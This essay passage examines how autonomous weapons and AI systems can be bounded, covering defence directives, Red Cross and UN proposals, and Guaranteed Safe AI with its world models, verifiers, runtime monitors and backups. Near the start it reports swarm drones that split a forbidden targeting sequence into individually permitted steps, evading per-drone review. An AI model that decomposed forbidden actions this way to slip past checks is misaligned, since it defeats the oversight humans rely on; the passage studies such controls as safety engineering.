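According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but not a complete rewrite. CSIS would go further and count the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The swarm experiments support that approach. In one, vehicles divided a forbidden targeting sequence so that each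 performed a single permitted step. Only the mission monitor detected the sequence, and a review of each drone on its own would miss it.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments adopt binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also recommended requiring that people be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

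Each of these limits gives people a condition they can check beforehand, in place of a judgement the weapon's software would have to make. Software that may attack only radar transmitters in an empty stretch of sea can go wrong in far fewer ways than software that must tell fighters from civilians in a village. The Red Cross gives no figures for area or duration, so much would still depend on how governments and commanders applied the rules.

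After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

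Military organisations are moving faster. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work by October 2027, about a year before the experts' two years are up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

### Military objections

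One argument for more autonomy is that a weapon that needs human approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its link. This is a reason not to require approval for every attack, but a much weaker reason to drop limits on area and time, which a weapon can enforce without a link. The enemy can also jam satellite navigation, but not an onboard clock. A time limit therefore crudely limits area too, because a drone that flies at 30 m/s for at most 10 minutes can't get more than 18 km from its launch point without help from the wind, whatever false position it receives.

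Another objection is that countermeasures become obsolete before they can be tested and approved. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force who rejects "slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast. The spokesperson was talking about acquiring defences against drones, where delay can lead to deaths, not about limits on autonomy. A composed controller can reduce the conflict between testing and speed. During the X-62A flights, engineers changed the AI agents almost daily while keeping the same protective system. A drone's software could change as often if its limits on area and time stayed in a separate, tested component. New target-recognition software would still need its own tests, because those limits don't check whether the drone has chosen the right target.

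Fixed limits also help an enemy who learns them. Enemy troops can wait until a weapon's time runs out or move their launchers just outside its area. Commanders can vary the limits between missions, but some targets will still escape. These escapes reduce the weapon's military value but don't make it more dangerous to civilians.

The hardest objection to answer is that an opponent may not accept the same limits, and a state that keeps them could then lose to one that doesn't. Inspectors can count missiles, but a time limit is a number in software that nobody can read from outside and an operator could change in minutes. Commanders have their own reason to limit weapons near friendly forces, since a weapon that leaves its area may hit their own troops. That incentive gives much less protection to civilians deep in enemy territory.

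## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs against a model of the world

Limits on area and time reduce how much of the world a safety argument has to describe. Guaranteed Safe AI is more ambitious, because engineers would describe everything relevant to safety in an explicit mathematical model, and an AI could act only when a proof showed that its action was safe in that model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) present it as a family of approaches for systems ranging from self-driving cars to AI more capable than people. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems, because testers may miss a serious fault and conditions change after the tests. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under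 0.4 per cent per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that a warehouse robot hits somebody on at most 2 in 100,000 crossings of an aisle. The verifier tries to show that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. A weaker verifier gives an estimate that becomes reliable only as computing time grows.

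The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each of its outputs, much as a Simplex monitor does. The AI can also do the hard work of finding the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, causal models that experts have audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds of model, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

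Yu's (2026) survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that accuracy alone does not show a world model to be safe. For example, if a child steps out from behind one parked van in 100,000, a model that always predicts an empty road is right 99.999 per cent of the time but misses every child. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that software can verify. Earlier work has measured the error that such a simplification introduces, but this proposal is still a research vision rather than a finished system.

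### A bound that holds across several models

Some uncertainty can be described with probabilities, such as how often a tested brake fails. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. The model then contains a set of possibilities, and the guarantee must hold for each.

Suppose the robot's brakes fail on 1 in 10,000 stops. Nobody knows how often people will step in front of it, so the engineers keep three models. The robot hits someone if a person steps out and the brakes fail.

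| Model | Crossings where someone steps out | Collisions per 100,000 crossings | Collisions if half the people can get out of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet aisle | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Normal aisle | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Busy aisle | 30% | 3 | 1.5 |

If the engineers considered the three models equally likely, the average would be 1.2 collisions per 100,000 crossings, within the limit of 2. But in a busy aisle the collision rate would exceed the limit, so the verifier must reject the plan. If the robot moves slowly enough for half the people to get out of its way, the rate is within the limit under all three models and the verifier can approve the plan.

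The engineers could also assume that someone steps out on every crossing. The bound would then hold however often people stepped out, but the robot would have to move slowly enough for four in five of them to get out of the way. A model that includes everything the real world can do, and probably much that it can't, is called a sound over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible.

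They also show how to allow for doubt about the whole model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, this is 99.99 per cent over ten seconds, 96.5 per cent over an hour and 42 per cent over a day. The value of ε has to come from evidence outside the model.

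### Noticing a mismatch in time

As with the highway controller, a monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions while the AI operates. If they didn't match, the monitor would disable the AI, or hand control to a backup system if a sudden shutdown would be dangerous. However, a probabilistic model is harder to show wrong, because a single unusual event may be due to chance.

The monitor can quickly detect a change in how often common events happen. Suppose that during a fire drill, people step in front of the robot on 12 of 20 crossings. Even under the busy-aisle model, the chance of a count that high is only about 0.5 per cent, which is good reason for the monitor to intervene.

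Rare events are harder to detect. Suppose wear makes the brakes fail on 1 in 1,000 stops instead of 1 in 10,000. The collision rate is then ten times what the verifier approved, but there is a 61 per cent chance of no failure in the next 500 stops. The first failure the monitor records may be the one that injures somebody. Engineers could measure how far the robot rolls at every stop, which might reveal the wear earlier, but they would have to know in advance that this was worth measuring.

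Some mismatches do not show up in the data. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stay 2 m from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car still records the required distance, so the data show no problem. Detecting this near miss would require working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

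### Trusting the backup

The backup takes over when the world model has proved wrong, so its proof must not depend on the part that failed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving it fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. In the robot example, the backup might stop the robot and keep it still. That is still sensible if people step out more often than expected, but not if the brakes are worn. The robot would then need a separate way to stop, such as a spring-loaded brake that engages when the power is cut.

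Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using formal verification to remove bugs from the backup's software. Verification would help, but it wouldn't show that the backup action suits the situation. Investigators found no software fault that contributed to the Cruise crash, yet the taxi's fallback maneuver dragged a pedestrian. Trusting a backup therefore also requires evidence from the situations in which it will take over, including collisions and sensor failures.

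### Dietterich's objection: unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, raised a more general objection to David Manheim's proposal for provably safe cars. A controller can be cautious at the right moments only if its perception system estimates its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this estimation problem solved for random variation in familiar conditions, but not for things the system has never encountered. The system can detect something new only if its internal representation separates the new from the familiar, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this.

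Dietterich's slides illustrate the difficulty with a network that was trained to recognise six classes of image and then given images from four new classes. The network's internal representations of many new images were mixed in with those of familiar ones, so it could not detect that these images were new. Training on far more varied data helps, but no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

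Prediction has a similar problem, because companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move in unfamiliar ways. Dietterich concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know.

This argument is stronger for perception than for prediction. A proof that assumes that road users can move in any direction at up to 10 m/s covers a rider on a one-wheeled electric board, even if the designers had never heard of one. But the car must still detect that something is there, even if it doesn't recognise the board.

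### Objections about models, specifications and scale

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors, but it did not show that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

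Dickson expects the most worrying AI threats to be much harder to model because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate starting data. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Specifications are difficult too. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it is unclear what a proof that a chatbot never misinforms would have to show.

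*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by a maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, makes the related complaint that requiring a proof against a world model has only "moved" the problem. Someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. The talk also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools.

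The objection about size applies to proofs about a network's internal workings. It is much weaker when the verifier checks only the network's outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow. The objection about the world model applies in both cases.

DNA synthesis has become a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote in *Provably safe systems* that synthesis machines in a provably safe infrastructure would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later explained that the machine would need to prove only that a sequence was on a list approved by a biosafety board. That is far more feasible, but it proves only that the machine follows the list, and the board must still judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

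### Shrinking the assumptions

In a comment, Dietterich also proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring the field's progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. This measure works well when one assumption is clearly weaker than another. For example, a following-distance proof that assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² covers every case that a proof with a 6 m/s² limit does, plus harder braking.

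The measure is less useful when two proofs make different kinds of assumption, such as dry roads in one and a perfect map in the other. The measure also counts only the assumptions that someone has written down, so it does not answer Dietterich's original objection.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written braking figure more easily than one hidden in training data, but the written figure can still be wrong.

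They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker because the AI needs to predict only what matters to its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant way of causing harm. The AI may also rely on a model that no person can understand. And an AI can cause harm through incompetence, which requires no accurate model.

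Although one critic questioned the need for runtime monitoring when there is a guarantee, monitoring is needed because the guarantee holds only while the world model matches the environment. However, a monitor detects only some of the model's errors.

### Narrower tasks and shorter horizons

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies to the critics that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if the exact temperature can't be predicted. Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to fields with well-understood science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for building safe chatbots.

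This answers much of Dickson's objection by giving up the hardest cases. A critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was developed complained that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to show that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect critical infrastructure and limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. By that reasoning, verified software for a water plant would be useful even though it would not make a general-purpose AI safe elsewhere.

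A guarantee can also be limited to a shorter period. For example, a verifier might approve the AI's operation for ten seconds at a time, and the AI would have to stop or hand over control if the verifier did not renew its approval. This makes the calculations easier because possible futures have less time to diverge. Even Dickson accepts that guarantees about rough approximations may be possible over short periods.

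However, shorter approvals do not automatically reduce the total risk. With the figures above, each ten-second approval has a 99.99 per cent guarantee, but over the 360 approvals in an hour the guarantee falls to 96.5 per cent, the same as for a single hour-long approval. Renewal helps if new observations reveal a modelling error before it causes harm. As in online verification, each proof must also cover the time the backup needs to reach safety.

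### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

Standard Bayesian learning normally requires the true model, or an equivalent one, to be among its candidates, as do the algorithms that choose among candidate models of a car or an enemy. Manheim agrees with Dietterich that possibilities outside the model are a critical problem and supports work on infra-Bayesian methods to address it.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For the robot, it might state that the brakes fail on at most 1 in 10,000 stops, whatever people do. Mathematically, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, one for each way the unspecified parts might behave. The method scores each action by its worst expected result across the set. The hypothesis can be true even if something happens in the warehouse that no engineer foresaw, such as a person riding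 through on an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

This is the most direct of the replies to Dietterich, because the list no longer has to contain a complete description of the real world. It still needs at least one partial description that is true and informative enough to justify an action. Worn brakes would make the robot's hypothesis false. A hypothesis that also made no assumption about the brakes would remain true, but its worst case would include a robot that never stops, so it could not justify moving. The method also does not supply a sensor reading for an object that the camera missed.

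### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that advanced AI could control physical and business systems under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

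The aims of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme have changed considerably. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking models and proofs. This change is evidence against Dickson's prediction that AI would not greatly help such methods until it was superintelligent, if ever, although writing proofs is easier to automate than establishing that a model is true.

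ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and that Dalrymple remains an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other systems quickly. It is due to end in late 2027.

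The plan still includes physical systems as a later goal, and its design for them is essentially the Simplex architecture with a proof covering the whole combination. One project has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA gives no measured safety results from this project.

Neither the 2024 paper nor ARIA's accounts of its programme report a test of the full scheme (world model, specification, verifier, monitor and backup) on a physical machine, though individual parts have been demonstrated. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That is strong evidence that verified software defends against hacking, but not that the helicopter would avoid a crash in bad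 weather. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing statistical guarantees for a neural network's perception while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Without published failure rates, those tests show that engineers can try the method on a real aircraft, but not how safe it makes the landing.
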